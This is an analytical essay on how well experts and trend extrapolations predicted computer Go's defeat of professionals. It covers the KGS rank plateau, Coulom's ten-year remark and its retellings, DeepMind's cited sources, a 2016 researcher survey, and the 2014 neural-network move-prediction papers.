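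Alan was right, since AlphaGo beat Fan Hui three years and four months later and Lee Sedol five months after that. It is harder to say how many of the others were wrong, because "90 years" could mean "within 90 years" or "about 90 years from now". On the first reading, everyone who expected a win within ten years should have raised a hand at 90 and kept it up. Only 4 per cent had a hand up at 90, which suggests that most people took the second reading or did not vote. But someone who raised a hand at ten years might have meant "within ten years", and that person was right too. The word "crack" is also ambiguous, because it could mean beating a professional, beating the champion or working out perfect play.

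The order of events also favoured long answers. The audience had just heard a famous computer scientist describe how foolish short forecasts for chess had been, and the first number they were offered was 100. People tend to stay close to a number they have been given, which psychologists call anchoring. Choosing a short horizon also meant raising a hand in front of a thousand colleagues, and many people seem not to have raised theirs at all.

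Nobody polled the Turing Award winners separately, though later retellings sometimes present this as a vote of the winners. The 33 winners made up about 3 per cent of the people at the conference, and 4 per cent of everyone there would be more than 40 people. According to the ACM's official programme (2012), Thompson's panel was about computer systems design. The panel on artificial intelligence, with Marvin Minsky, Judea Pearl, Edward Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy, had met that morning. There is no record of how any of those four voted, or whether they were in the room.

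Most of the audience worked in other parts of computer science and had no particular reason to follow Go programs. Even programmers who liked the game were slow to hear about the programs' progress. In February 2012, a month after Zen beat Tromp, Ball described a recent conversation about new ways for websites to tell people from computers. The other person had suggested making visitors solve Go problems, thinking that computers couldn't.

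## What extrapolated playing strength implied, 2011 to 2015

The people who raised their hands at the Turing centenary were guessing, but KGS already had public figures that allowed a better forecast. A forecaster could extrapolate the trend knowing only how fast Zen's rank was rising and how far it still was from professional level.

### Zen's ranks and the handicap games

Zen held 1 dan on KGS in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in early 2012, according to Ball's *Computers are very good at the game of Go*. Other accounts give slightly different dates, partly because a program may reach a rank before it can hold it. The forum member yoyoma, who tracked these ranks, dated Zen's first stable 3 dan to August 2010 and its 5 dan to June 2011. In March 2012, yoyoma reported in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* that one of Zen's accounts had reached 6 dan and won 62 per cent of 58 rated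 games at that rank.

The handicap games against professionals showed a similar trend. These are the main ones from the match list on computer-go.info, all played on the full board.

| Date | Professional | Program | Handicap stones | Program's wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | Zen | 6 | 0–1 |
| November 2010 | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | Zen | 6 | 1–0 |
| August 2011 | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | Zen | 5 | 1–0 |
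| March 2012 | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | Zen | 5, then 4 | 2–0 |
| June 2012 | Chou Chun-hsun, 9 dan | Zen | 4 | 1–0 |
| March 2013 | Ishida Yoshio, 9 dan | Crazy Stone and Zen | 4 | 1–1 |
| March 2014 | Yoda Norimoto, 9 dan | Crazy Stone | 4 | 1–0 |
| March 2014 | Yoda Norimoto, 9 dan | Zen | 4 | 0–1 |
| March 2015 | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | DolBaram | 4 | 1–0 |
| March 2015 | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | Crazy Stone | 3 | 0–1 |
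| May 2015 | Miori Shimosaka, 2 dan | Zen | 3 | 0–1 |
| November 2015 | Lian Xiao, 7 dan | DolBaram | 4, 5, then 6 | 1–2 |

In November 2009 Zen lost to a 4-dan professional despite receiving six handicap stones, but less than two and a half years later it beat a 9-dan with four. The improvement then stopped, and apart from AlphaGo, no program on the list beat a professional with fewer than four stones until 23 March 2016, when Zen beat Kobayashi Koichi with three.

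### Four stones for four years

Some of this plateau could come from how organisers set up the games, since a program can only win with three stones if it is offered three. But the programs didn't get better at four stones either. They split their games with Ishida in 2013 and with Yoda in 2014, and Zen lost with four stones to a 1-dan professional at a conference in 2015. Both attempts at three stones in 2015 failed.

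The KGS ranks also did not change. In March 2015 the American Go E-Journal gave Zen's rank as 5 or 6 dan, the same as three years earlier. In a poster advertising the game against Shimosaka, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI, 2015) rated Go programs at only about amateur 5 or 6 dan. In a doctoral thesis on Go programs, *囲碁に対する2つの情報工学的アプローチ* ("Two Information-Engineering Approaches to Go"), Araki (2017) wrote that the programs had "hardly improved" between about 2012 and 2015.

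Go players had not expected this. When yoyoma reported Zen's 6 dan in March 2012, he attached a poll on when a program would hold 7 dan. Of the 27 people who voted, 22 chose two years or less. One forum member, hyperpape, wrote that even two years would be "a major slowdown", and recalled that many players had once expected programs to stall soon after reaching the dan ranks. Zen, reportedly with the help of neural networks, reached 7 dan almost four years after the poll, on 28 January 2016, the day after Google announced AlphaGo's win. Nobody in the poll had picked three to five years. So players who followed the programs closely had been too optimistic on this smaller question, while the ten-year claim was too pessimistic.

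### What the ranks left out

A KGS rank depends on how fast the games are. Zen's 6-dan account gave each player only nine periods of 15 seconds, a speed that weakens people more than programs. A slower Zen account, with 20 minutes per player and then periods of 30 seconds, reached 5 dan about seven months after the fast one did. One reader of *Computers are very good at the game of Go* guessed that Zen would play like a European 3 dan in tournament games of an hour and a half per player. Results with an hour per player give his guess some support. Franz-Josef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan, won even matches 3–1 against Crazy Stone in 2014 and against Zen in 2015.

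Many of the rated games were also easy to arrange but poor tests of strength. When Zen reached 7 dan in 2016, Uberdude, a British 4 dan, looked through its games and found that most were handicap games against low-dan players, with only one even game against another 7 dan. Professionals usually played one exhibition game, and the result of a single game between players of similar strength is close to random.

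The programs' hardware also changed. Zen used 16 processor cores in some games at the end of 2009, 26 in August 2011 and 30 in November 2012. According to JSAI, it still used 30 in 2015. Other programs ran on laptops or supercomputers, so the difference between two points on a graph of the best program's strength may be due more to hardware than to software.

A forecast depends most on how the ranks are spaced. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts all the games on one scale by assuming that an amateur rank is worth one stone and a professional rank a third of a stone. On this scale, a 1-dan professional equals a 6⅓-dan amateur, and a 9-dan professional equals a 9-dan amateur. A handicap of *n* stones counts as *n* − ½ stones. The page lists weaknesses in this scheme, including that it treats ranks from different countries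 and servers as the same.

A professional's rank is a poor guide to current strength. A contributor to the forum thread *Mamumamu0413's best rating site ever?* plotted the highest, average and lowest rating of Japanese professionals at each dan, and called the spread "extreme". Takemiya, Ishida and Cho were all 9 dan, but they had won their biggest titles decades earlier. A program that beat them with four stones might still have needed more against Lee Sedol.

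### The published extrapolations

Robert Hearn, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, made one of the earliest calculations in August 2008, after MoGo beat the 8-dan professional Kim Myungwan with nine stones. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, a message to a mailing list for Go programmers, Hearn cited one of MoGo's developers, who had said that the program won 63 per cent of games against itself when it had twice the computing power. Hearn took each doubling to be worth half a stone. A full stone would then need four times the power, which takes about four years at the usual pace of hardware progress. Kim thought eight stones would give a hard game, so Hearn estimated that MoGo would catch up with him in 8 × 4 = 32 years, or around 2040.

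Hearn found this "surprisingly long" and said that ten years seemed intuitively more reasonable. He had knowingly left out better programming, but guessed that it would shorten the wait by only a decade or so. By March 2012 Zen needed five fewer stones against a 9-dan than MoGo had needed against Kim, a gain that took three and a half years instead of the twenty his rule implies. By a rough estimate from the same rule, running Zen on a cluster with 30 cores instead of 16 would be worth less than half a stone. Most of Zen's improvement must have come from something else, presumably better programming.

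A forecast based on the measured improvement of programs would include both causes. Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, made one in 2011. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), published the day before the Lee Sedol match, reports that Yamashita extended the trend and found that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, in 2015. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, considered this one year off, which makes it the most accurate of these forecasts. His summary does not give the rate of improvement or the gap in strength that Yamashita used, but a gap of four stones closing at one stone a year would produce the same date.

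The best-documented figure for the rate of improvement comes from the researcher Katja Grace's 2013 report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. She plotted Zen's average KGS rating in each month in which it played tournament games, and found progress "close to one dan per year". She checked this against a list from the Go wiki Sensei's Library, which counts a rank only if a program has held it for 20 rated games in a row. The list also showed progress of about one stone a year. Both series come from KGS, so they share its faults. For earlier years she had little more than informed guesses, mainly from David Fotland. He had warned that his estimates were poor for the period before programs played on KGS, because programs rarely entered human tournaments.

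Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, used the same rate in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that if Go programs kept improving by about one dan a year, they "might beat the human world champion in about a decade". This is the published extrapolation closest to the ten-year claim. It appeared less than two years before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. It is about beating the world champion, and "might" makes it a cautious estimate rather than a minimum.

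At one dan a year, a decade implies a gap of about ten ranks. Bostrom did not say how he measured the gap, but there are ten ranks above amateur 6 dan, namely amateur 7 dan and the nine professional dans. However, the steps between professional ranks are much smaller than those between amateur ranks, as Grace also noted in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

### A worked example

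In mid-2012, a forecaster could have fitted a straight line to Zen's yearly ranks of 1, 3, 4 and 5 dan. The best fit rises by 1.3 dan a year, somewhat faster than Grace's figure.

By early 2015 there were three more years of data. The handicap games suggest a strength of about 5.5 dan in both 2013 and 2014, because computer-go.info's scale puts a 9-dan professional at 9 and counts a four-stone handicap as 3.5. Zen's KGS rank of 5 or 6 dan gives the same value for 2015. The best-fit line through all seven points rises by 0.71 dan a year, but the one through the last four, from 2012 to 2015, rises by only 0.15.

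Since 5.5 dan is also a fair estimate for mid-2012, when Zen's slow account was at 5 dan and its fast one at 6, the gap was about the same on both dates. Its size depends on where the professionals are on the scale:

- If a 9-dan professional equals a 9-dan amateur, as computer-go.info assumes, the gap is 3.5 stones.
- Players who answered Althöfer in 2012 thought that KGS 9 dan was close to professional level. If the weakest professionals are at 9 and each professional dan adds a third of a stone, the top is at about 11.7 and the gap is 6.2 stones.
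- If every professional dan counts as a full rank, a 9-dan professional is at 16 and the gap is 10.5 stones.

The wait in years is the gap in strength divided by the rate of improvement. For example, a program 6.2 stones behind in March 2015 and improving by 0.71 dan a year would catch up in 8.6 years, in late 2023.

| Forecast made in | Rate (dan a year) | Gap of 3.5 stones | Gap of 6.2 stones | Gap of 10.5 stones |
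|---|---|---|---|---|
| mid-2012 | 1.3 (Zen, 2009–2012) | 2015 | 2017 | 2020 |
| mid-2012 | 1.0 (Grace's rate) | 2016 | 2018 | 2023 |
| early 2015 | 1.0 (Grace's rate) | 2018 | 2021 | 2025 |
| early 2015 | 0.71 (2009–2015) | 2020 | 2023 | 2029 |
| early 2015 | 0.15 (2012–2015) | 2038 | 2056 | 2085 |

The handicap games help choose between the columns. A program 10.5 stones behind the top professionals should not have beaten even veteran 9-dans with a four-stone handicap, so that gap is too wide. A gap of 3.5 stones looks too narrow, because Zen should then have beaten Shimosaka with three stones, and it lost. In 2015 Zen also lost twice to the 6-dan professional Chou Ping-chiang when he gave it four stones, and won when he gave it five. DolBaram needed six stones to beat Lian Xiao. These are only a few games, but they fit a gap of five or six stones to a strong active professional.

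Choosing the rate is harder, because the ranks available in early 2015 could not show whether the plateau was temporary. Someone who thought it was would have used something like Grace's rate and forecast 2021, while someone who expected it to last would have concluded that most living players would never see a program beat the champion.

The dates are earlier for the first-professional milestone, a win over any professional in an even game. If the weakest professionals are at 6⅓ dan, the gap in early 2015 was less than one stone, and a program improving by 0.71 dan a year would close it in 2016. If they are at 9 dan, the gap was 3.5 stones and would close in 2020. The paper in Nature described this win as "at least a decade away", but the wait is that long only if we assume both the plateau and the higher estimate of professional strength.

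### Whether the trend gave ten years

Brundage doubted that trend extrapolations would have given "10 years or more" at any point in recent years, though he admitted that he had not looked closely at them, and he was writing after the Fan Hui result. The calculation for 2012 supports him. Assuming a realistic gap between programs and the best players, both rates implied that programs would overtake those players in five or six years.

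For early 2015 he is right by a small margin at best. A gap of 6.2 stones would take about six years to close at Grace's rate, and between eight and nine at the average rate since 2009. Giving the plateau any extra weight soon pushes the wait past ten years. Brundage knew about the slowdown and thought it would have led Yamashita to adjust his forecast, but put more weight on the burst of progress just before the announcement. Zen's 7 dan rank in January 2016 would indeed have cut the gap to 4.7 stones and the wait to between six and seven years.

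Bostrom's forecast of a decade is therefore easier to defend than his reasoning for it. A rate of one dan a year gives ten years only if the gap is much wider than the handicap games allow. But a forecaster in 2014 who assumed a gap of six stones and a rate of 0.6 dan a year, to account for the slowdown, would also have arrived at a decade. The public record supported ten years as a best guess for when a program would beat the world champion, but not as a minimum, because other reasonable assumptions gave four or six years.

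None of these lines could be used to predict when someone would find a better method. Zen's rise from 2009 to 2012 came from a new method, MCTS, and the record includes too few such changes to estimate how often they occur. Even the steady growth in computing power had done little for Go programs in the years just before MCTS.

The trend was also based mostly on KGS programs written by one programmer or a small team with a few computers. Brundage argued that a forecaster should have expected progress above the trend if a company put a large team and far more hardware on the problem. That adjustment is sensible, but forecasters would have had to guess its size, and they could not have told from the ranks whether it was needed yet, because AlphaGo had not played publicly on KGS.

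## The 2014 interview and other sources given for the ten-year figure

DeepMind's scientists took their ten-year figure partly from an interview of March 2014, when Go programs had made no progress beyond four handicap stones for two years. Crazy Stone had just beaten Yoda Norimoto, a 9-dan professional, with that handicap. Alan Levinovitz, an assistant professor of philosophy and religion who was covering the event for Wired, asked the program's author, Rémi Coulom, when a machine would win without one. Wired published his article, *The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game That Computers Still Can't Win*, on 12 May, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"* (2014). (The 1965 article by Good has the same main title.)

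### Coulom's answer

Levinovitz had gone to Tokyo for the UEC Cup, a yearly tournament for Go programs at the University of Electro-Communications. Each finalist earned a game against a professional. Crazy Stone lost the final to Zen after a fight in which two groups of stones raced to capture each other. It counted a doomed group as safe and overestimated its chances until the game was lost. The following week it played Yoda and held on to the lead from its four-stone handicap. Near the end it was eleven points ahead, but it lost some of that lead through useless moves because its algorithm maximised the chance of winning regardless of the margin.

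When Levinovitz asked his question after the match, Coulom replied, "I think maybe ten years." He added, "But I do not like to make predictions."

Levinovitz only paraphrased his question to Coulom, without naming an opponent. The obvious one was Yoda, whom Crazy Stone had just played and who had led the Japanese team to victory over Korea in 2006. Elsewhere in the article, Levinovitz wrote about machines beating "a top human Go player". Coulom's answer therefore fits beating a top player better than beating a professional for the first time, although the paper in Nature cites it for the latter. Nobody asked him about a professional of Fan Hui's strength, and he might well have given a shorter time.

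If "maybe ten years" was Coulom's best guess, the date he gave was March 2024. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol two years after the interview, so his guess was about eight years too late.

Few people were better placed than Coulom to judge the programs. He had described a form of MCTS in 2006, and his program Crazy Stone had beaten Ishida Yoshio with four stones in the same exhibition a year earlier. He also had a doctorate in neural networks and reinforcement learning, which he had used to train simulated robots to swim, so he knew the kinds of methods that DeepMind later applied to Go. He was less able to judge the professionals, and told Levinovitz that they explained their moves at too high a level for him to understand.

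Coulom also knew how little effort went into the programs. He had stopped working on Go for nearly two years, discouraged because neither the public nor his university gave him the recognition he thought he deserved. He might have given up if a Japanese software company had not offered to license Crazy Stone in 2010. If he expected research to continue on that scale, his estimate was bound to be too long once a company like Google took an interest. But he did not state his assumptions or explain why he chose ten years.

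### Why ten years seemed optimistic

Levinovitz thought that even ten years might be too short. He was surprised to learn from programmers that success would depend almost entirely on the quality of the code and have little to do with faster computers. If so, the date depended on when somebody had the next good idea. Progress had stalled in the 1990s and again by 2004, and the second stall ended only with MCTS. Levinovitz suggested that the lack of progress over the previous year could mean that programs needed another breakthrough as big as MCTS before they could challenge professionals.

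Levinovitz found support for this in a study by Michael Harré, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sydney. Harré had measured how well he could predict a player's next move from the stones in one part of the board. Stronger players' moves were more predictable up to near-professional level, but beyond that point moves became less predictable again. Harré's best guess was that professionals were taking more account of the rest of the board. Levinovitz wondered whether programs would stop improving at the same point.

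The finding is weak evidence for such a wall. It concerns how hard it is to imitate professionals using local patterns, and a program can beat a professional without being able to predict their moves. But it fit what programmers already knew about the older programs, which handled local fights much better than the board as a whole.

Levinovitz also wrote that in 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's builders, had "said much the same thing" as Coulom. Both gave ten years, but Hsu's ten years ended in 2017 and Coulom's in 2024.

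### What other specialists expected in 2014

According to Levinovitz, programmers were "virtually unanimous" that computers would eventually beat the best human players, but Go players were less sure. Will Lockhart, who directed a documentary about the game, called it an open question whether programs would ever do so, and said that people who knew how strong professionals were had doubts. Coulom's guess was thus fairly optimistic compared with what many players thought.

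The ten-year estimate was less optimistic than the view of Jonathan Schaeffer, who had spent decades writing game-playing programs. In their July article, Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto wrote only that programs would "eventually" match the best human players. But according to a note at the end of the online version, IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, Schaeffer by then found it plausible that a computer would beat Go's grandmasters "soon". "Ten years ago, I thought that wouldn't happen in my lifetime," he said.

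"Soon" is the magazine's paraphrase and could mean three years or eight. Still, Schaeffer was becoming more optimistic during the plateau. A table in the article by Schaeffer and colleagues rates programs in nine games, and Go on the full board is the only one in which they had not reached professional level. On the 9-by-9 board, programs were already as good as the best professionals.

The three researchers expected to close the gap by refining MCTS with a little more knowledge of the game. They admired the method because it did not have to evaluate positions, and they looked forward to a "triumph of ignorance". They were also unimpressed by attempts to write programs that could learn any game from its rules, a task for which no form of machine learning had yet worked well. AlphaGo used MCTS, but much of its advantage came from learning to evaluate positions. Schaeffer was right to be optimistic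 about the date, but nothing in the article suggests that he foresaw how computers would master Go.

Readers of the article also disagreed with one another. On 26 May the blog Information Processing reprinted Coulom's answer, and one reader commented that he predicted "never". Another thought ten more years "should do the trick" but found it hard to say because the budget for Go research was so small. A third, Alex Lamb, asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks and reinforcement learning on Go, though he did not expect the combination to match the best programs. Seventeen months later AlphaGo, which combined both with MCTS, beat Fan Hui.

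A decade was therefore a respectable estimate in 2014. In a book published that year, Nick Bostrom gave about the same figure for beating the world champion. But it was not a consensus, since Schaeffer, who knew the field at least as well as Bostrom, thought a win might come soon.

### How one programmer became "experts"

In a 2014 summary of Levinovitz's article, the website Big Think wrote, "Experts predict that computer dominance in Go remains at least 10 years out." Coulom was one person, and he had said "maybe" rather than "at least". The words "at least" may come from Levinovitz's own comment that another ten years could prove too optimistic. "Dominance" is also a stronger word than Coulom's questioner had used, because it suggests that computers would win regularly.

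Big Think then explained the forecast by saying that the moves of top professionals become less predictable "as the game progresses". This garbles Harré's result, since he compared weaker players with stronger ones, not the beginning of a game with the end. He also gave no date. Big Think thus combined one man's guess with Harré's study and attributed the combination to experts in general.

A second retelling, Kill Screen's *It will be an awful long time before coders come close to cracking Go*, left out the ten-year figure. It also quoted Harré, and its headline is more pessimistic than anything Coulom said.

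One programmer's estimate had already been attributed to "experts" long before DeepMind's announcement. DeepMind's scientists cited Levinovitz directly, and there is no sign that they relied on Big Think. They may have made the same simplification themselves, which is easy to do because readers tend to remember a ten-year estimate from the programmer of a leading program as the expert view.

In January 2016 Cade Metz, reporting on AlphaGo for Wired, did name Coulom. In the passage that Irpan quoted, Metz wrote that Coulom had predicted it would take another ten years for machines to beat "the best players without a head start". Metz kept the date, early 2014, but left out the "maybe" and Coulom's dislike of predictions. He also specified the opponent, which Levinovitz's question had not.

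Near the start of the same report, in the excerpt by Guess, Metz wrote that "many" people had expected another decade "as recently as last year". Coulom had spoken almost two years before the report. Metz may have meant other people, because he also mentioned AI experts outside Google who had doubted that same month whether a breakthrough was near. But a reader who reached the paragraph about Coulom would naturally take him as an example of the many.

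Irpan thought this was unfair to Coulom, who had made his remark before DeepMind published its first results on Go in December 2014. Irpan was sure Coulom had followed the research closely since then. We can't infer what Coulom expected in the autumn of 2015 from an estimate he made in March 2014. Netimperative quoted his reaction to the news: "It happened faster than I thought". This suggests he was still surprised, but doesn't show by how many years.

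MIT Technology Review gave the longest estimate, claiming that "just a couple of years ago" most Go players and game programmers had expected to wait several decades for a program as good as a human expert. That points to early 2014, when Coulom, a game programmer, said ten years. That summer Schaeffer, also a game programmer, was hopeful of a win "soon". The report names nobody who expected several decades. The claim is more plausible for Go players, some of whom doubted that computers would ever win, but the programmers whose 2014 views are best documented contradict it.

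### The references DeepMind gave

DeepMind named its sources for the ten-year figure only in the reference list of its *Nature* paper. Silver and colleagues cited Levinovitz's article, Schaeffer's *The games computers (and people) play* (2000) and Müller's *Computer Go* (2002).

Schaeffer and Müller also wrote the more hopeful 2014 article in IEEE Spectrum, with a third author. DeepMind's scientists therefore cited views that both men had published more than a decade earlier, rather than their more recent account. Any ten-year forecast in the older works would have run out by 2012. The older works can show that people once thought the feat was far off, which is all that the word "previously" in the Nature paper strictly requires, but not what anyone expected shortly before AlphaGo.

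That leaves Levinovitz's article as the only recent source. It mentions two forecasts in years, Hsu's from 2007 and Coulom's, and only Coulom's was current. His answer only partly supports the claim in Nature, because he guessed ten years while the paper gives ten years as a minimum, and he was probably thinking of a stronger opponent. It supports the "another 10 years" in the post by Silver and Hassabis even less, because only about eight of his ten years were left by January 2016.

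Hassabis was more careful when he spoke to reporters. Science News' *Machine triumphs in strategy game* reports that he told a news conference many researchers had thought a top human player would be safe for another "five or 10 years". This summarises the evidence better than either written version, because it allows for disagreement and its lower figure is close to what the more favourable extrapolations from KGS ranks implied. But the reports that repeated the claim mostly used the ten-year figure.

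### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

One programmer's guess is weak evidence of what a whole field believed, and people sometimes cite a large survey instead. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21 per cent) responded. Their answers to a question about Go can be mistaken for a forecast that had already failed.

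The respondents completed the survey between 3 May and 28 June 2016, starting seven weeks after AlphaGo finished its match against Lee Sedol on 15 March. Everyone knew by then that a computer could beat the best Go players, so the respondents were not predicting whether one could.

The question, given in full in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), was about a harder feat. It asked when a program could "defeat the best Go players" after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". For comparison, it added that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee Sedol about 50,000 in his life. On those figures, the program could train on only one game for every 2,000 that AlphaGo had used.

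The paper in Nature allows a rough check on this ratio. To train the value network alone, Silver and colleagues had the program play 30 million games against itself, 600 times Lee's estimated total, and took one position from each. The version that beat Fan Hui would therefore have failed the survey's condition by a wide margin, even if the figure of a hundred million was too high.

The researchers who ran the survey asked the question in two ways. They asked some respondents how many years it would take for the feat to have a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of being feasible, and the median answers were 3.5, 8.5 and 19.5 years. They asked others how likely the feat was to be feasible within 10, 20 or 50 years, and the median answers were 10, 25 and 60 per cent. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

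The survey question mentioned AlphaGo and set a condition about training games. Readers who overlook that condition may think AI researchers expected people to remain unbeaten at Go until the end of 2024, 8.5 years after the middle of 2016. Since AlphaGo won in March 2016, they would then conclude that the experts were wrong by almost nine years.

Their answers about other games suggest how much the training limit mattered.

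| Task in the survey | Years until an even chance | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players at least half the time, using video of the screen | 5 | 70% |
| Beat novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of training play | 5 | 40% |
| Beat the best Go players after no more games than they have played | 8.5 | 10% |

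StarCraft 2 is a fast war game in which players can't see everything their opponents do, and no program had yet beaten its best players. Respondents still thought a program was more likely to do this within ten years (70 per cent) than to win at Go with limited training (10 per cent). They are unlikely to have thought Go itself was harder for computers, since AlphaGo had just won. The comparison is rough because each person was asked about only four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random, and as few as 24 people may have considered any one task.

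The survey suggests that a single number like Coulom's depends partly on how the question is asked. Respondents asked for a date put an even chance of the Go feat 8.5 years away. Those asked for probabilities gave it only 25 per cent after 20 years and 60 per cent after 50, which implies 50 per cent after about 41 years if we draw a straight line between the two points. Grace and colleagues found differences of this kind in all their forecasting questions. Levinovitz had asked Coulom "when", the form that produced earlier forecasts in the survey. If he had asked how likely a win was within ten years, Coulom might have sounded more pessimistic while holding the same view.

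## Neural networks and changing expectations, December 2014 to January 2016

When Coulom guessed "maybe ten years" in March 2014, programs based on neural networks still played Go badly. That December, two research groups published networks that beat older programs without looking ahead. These results gave anyone who expected a ten-year wait good reason to reconsider.

### Two networks that predicted expert moves

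In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) trained a network to predict where a strong player would move next. Earlier programs of this kind had played poorly, and people who tried one rated it at 10 to 15 kyu.

The two researchers, at the University of Edinburgh, used a convolutional network, a design that had recently done very well at recognising images. The network receives the board as a stack of 19-by-19 grids, which mark each player's stones and how close each group is to capture. The first layer passes small filters over these grids, and each filter produces a high number where it finds a particular pattern of stones. The next layer detects patterns in those numbers, so each layer covers a larger part of the board than the one before. The last layer gives every point on the board a probability.

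Clark and Storkey trained the network on 14.7 million positions from recorded games, adjusting the filters so that the move the human had played became more probable. In a game, the program plays the most probable legal move without trying out replies or counting the score. On games it had not seen, the network correctly predicted 41.1 per cent of professionals' moves and 44.4 per cent of strong KGS players' moves. The best earlier results were 36.9 and 40.9 per cent.

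A group from the University of Toronto, Google DeepMind and Google Brain did better a few days later. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached 55.2 per cent on KGS games with a larger network of 12 layers. All four researchers went on to work on AlphaGo. One of them, Aja Huang, an amateur 6 dan, took the same test and scored about 52 per cent. (His colleague David Silver later admitted that Huang had been tired.)

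Part of the improvement came from adding how recently each stone had been played to the network's input. Clark and Storkey had left this out because they wanted the network to base its moves on the position and not just learn to play near the last move.

The table gives the share of games each network won without search. The 33 per cent figure comes from a test Huang ran after publication, on a faster computer than Clark and Storkey's.

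| Opponent | Clark and Storkey | Maddison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | 85–91% | 97% |
| Fuego 1.1, 10 seconds a move | 12–14% | 33% |
| MoGo, 100,000 random games a move | not tested | 46% |
| Pachi, 10,000 random games a move | not tested | 47% |
| Pachi, 100,000 random games a move | not tested | 11% |

Clark and Storkey estimated from these results that their network played at about 4 or 5 kyu. Huang calculated that DeepMind's network was 220 to 310 Elo points stronger, a difference of a rank or two. Zen was ranked 5 or 6 dan at the time, so the networks on their own were still six to nine ranks behind the best programs.

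The effect of network size mattered more for forecasting than the ranks. A three-layer DeepMind network predicted 48.0 per cent of moves and won 62 per cent of its games against GnuGo, while a twelve-layer network of the same width predicted 55.2 per cent and won 97 per cent. Both groups thought that even larger networks would do better, and Clark and Storkey had trained theirs in four days on a single graphics card.

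### Adding a network to the search

Maddison and colleagues noticed that their networks sometimes misjudged whether a large group of stones would survive, which a search can often determine by playing out further moves. An MCTS program spends much of its time on moves that no expert would consider, and it could use a network to identify which ones to skip.

In DeepMind's tests, the expert's move was among the network's ten highest-ranked moves 94 per cent of the time. A program that considered only those ten each turn would have 10,000 positions to examine after four moves, compared with 1.6 billion if it considered 200. If the network's misses are independent, the top ten would include the expert's move all four times in 78 per cent of cases. Clark and Storkey called building a network into a full Go program the "most obvious next step", and thought the result could surpass all existing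 programs.

The main difficulty was the network's speed. DeepMind's search could play 47,000 random games a second, but the network needed 0.15 seconds to evaluate a batch of 128 positions, or about 850 positions a second. Maddison and colleagues let the search continue while the network evaluated positions and used the results when they arrived, by which time the search had played about 7,000 more games. With 100,000 random games per move, this combination beat the network alone in 87 per cent of games. They reported no games between the combined program and Zen or Crazy Stone, so nobody outside the group could tell how close it was to the best programs.

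Other people saw the same opportunity. A thread on the forum LessWrong, named after the paper *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, opened with the remark that the approach looked like it would combine with MCTS. Several Go programmers already had the idea. When Hiroshi Yamashita sent Clark and Storkey's paper to the computer-go mailing list on 14 December, Álvaro Begué replied that he had been planning almost the same thing and also wanted to use a network to guide MCTS. Simberg (2014), another programmer, answered that he had the basics of such a program running but no suitable graphics card. About a month earlier, Begué had asked Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, whether anyone had used them to play Go, and LeCun didn't know of anyone.

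### What Go programmers made of the papers

Begué told a chess-programming forum about the list's reaction, in a thread also called *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*: "Most of us are excited about it." The DeepMind paper caused even more excitement. Huang (2014) announced it on the list on 19 December. Yamashita, whose 2011 extrapolation had programs catching up with the best humans in 2015, called the results "incredible". Erik van der Werf found them so impressive that they seemed "a bit suspicious", and asked for tests on professional games newer than the training data. Mark Wagner expected many people on the list to try combining networks with MCTS over the next few months.

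Hugh Perkins estimated that training DeepMind's network on rented computers would cost about $2,000. He wrote that this was too much for a weekend's fun but not outrageous for an organisation.

Nobody in Huang's thread said when a program would beat professionals, so we can't tell whether, or how far, the papers shortened programmers' forecasts. One objection on the list would have been a reason to leave those forecasts unchanged. Hideki Kato argued that the strength of an MCTS program depended mainly on how accurate its simulated games were, especially in life-and-death fights, and that better advice about which moves to try would help only a little. He quoted an observation David Fotland had made almost three years earlier. Near the end of one game, Zen had estimated its chances at 50 per cent and two other programs had estimated theirs at 60 and 70, because their simulations sometimes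 killed groups that were safe. Kato wrote that MCTS programs could not reach the next stage unless programmers fixed the simulations.

On 8 January 2015 Jonas Kahn suggested a way round this problem. He asked whether anyone had trained a convolutional network to evaluate positions, and proposed that it simply predict whether a player would win or lose. AlphaGo's value network does essentially this.

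The replies were discouraging. Darren Cook pointed out that even the best professionals have to count and read ahead to work out the score, so networks might be better for choosing moves and MCTS for scoring. Stefan Kaitschick thought the core lesson of MCTS was to "take your hands off that evaluation button". Detlef Schmicker had already mentioned in December that game records show which moves experts chose, but that good data for training an evaluation function was hard to find. He later tried training a network on win rates, according to a message on the list.

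In the winter of 2014–15, the programmers recognised that a network for choosing moves would make MCTS stronger. They were much less confident that a network could evaluate positions, so a forecaster who thought professional strength required both had some reason to stay cautious.

### Darkforest and Zen19X

DeepMind published no further results on Go for over a year. Silver had told the list that his group had approval to release only what was in the paper. People who wanted to see what neural networks could do therefore had to watch other programs during 2015, particularly one from Facebook.

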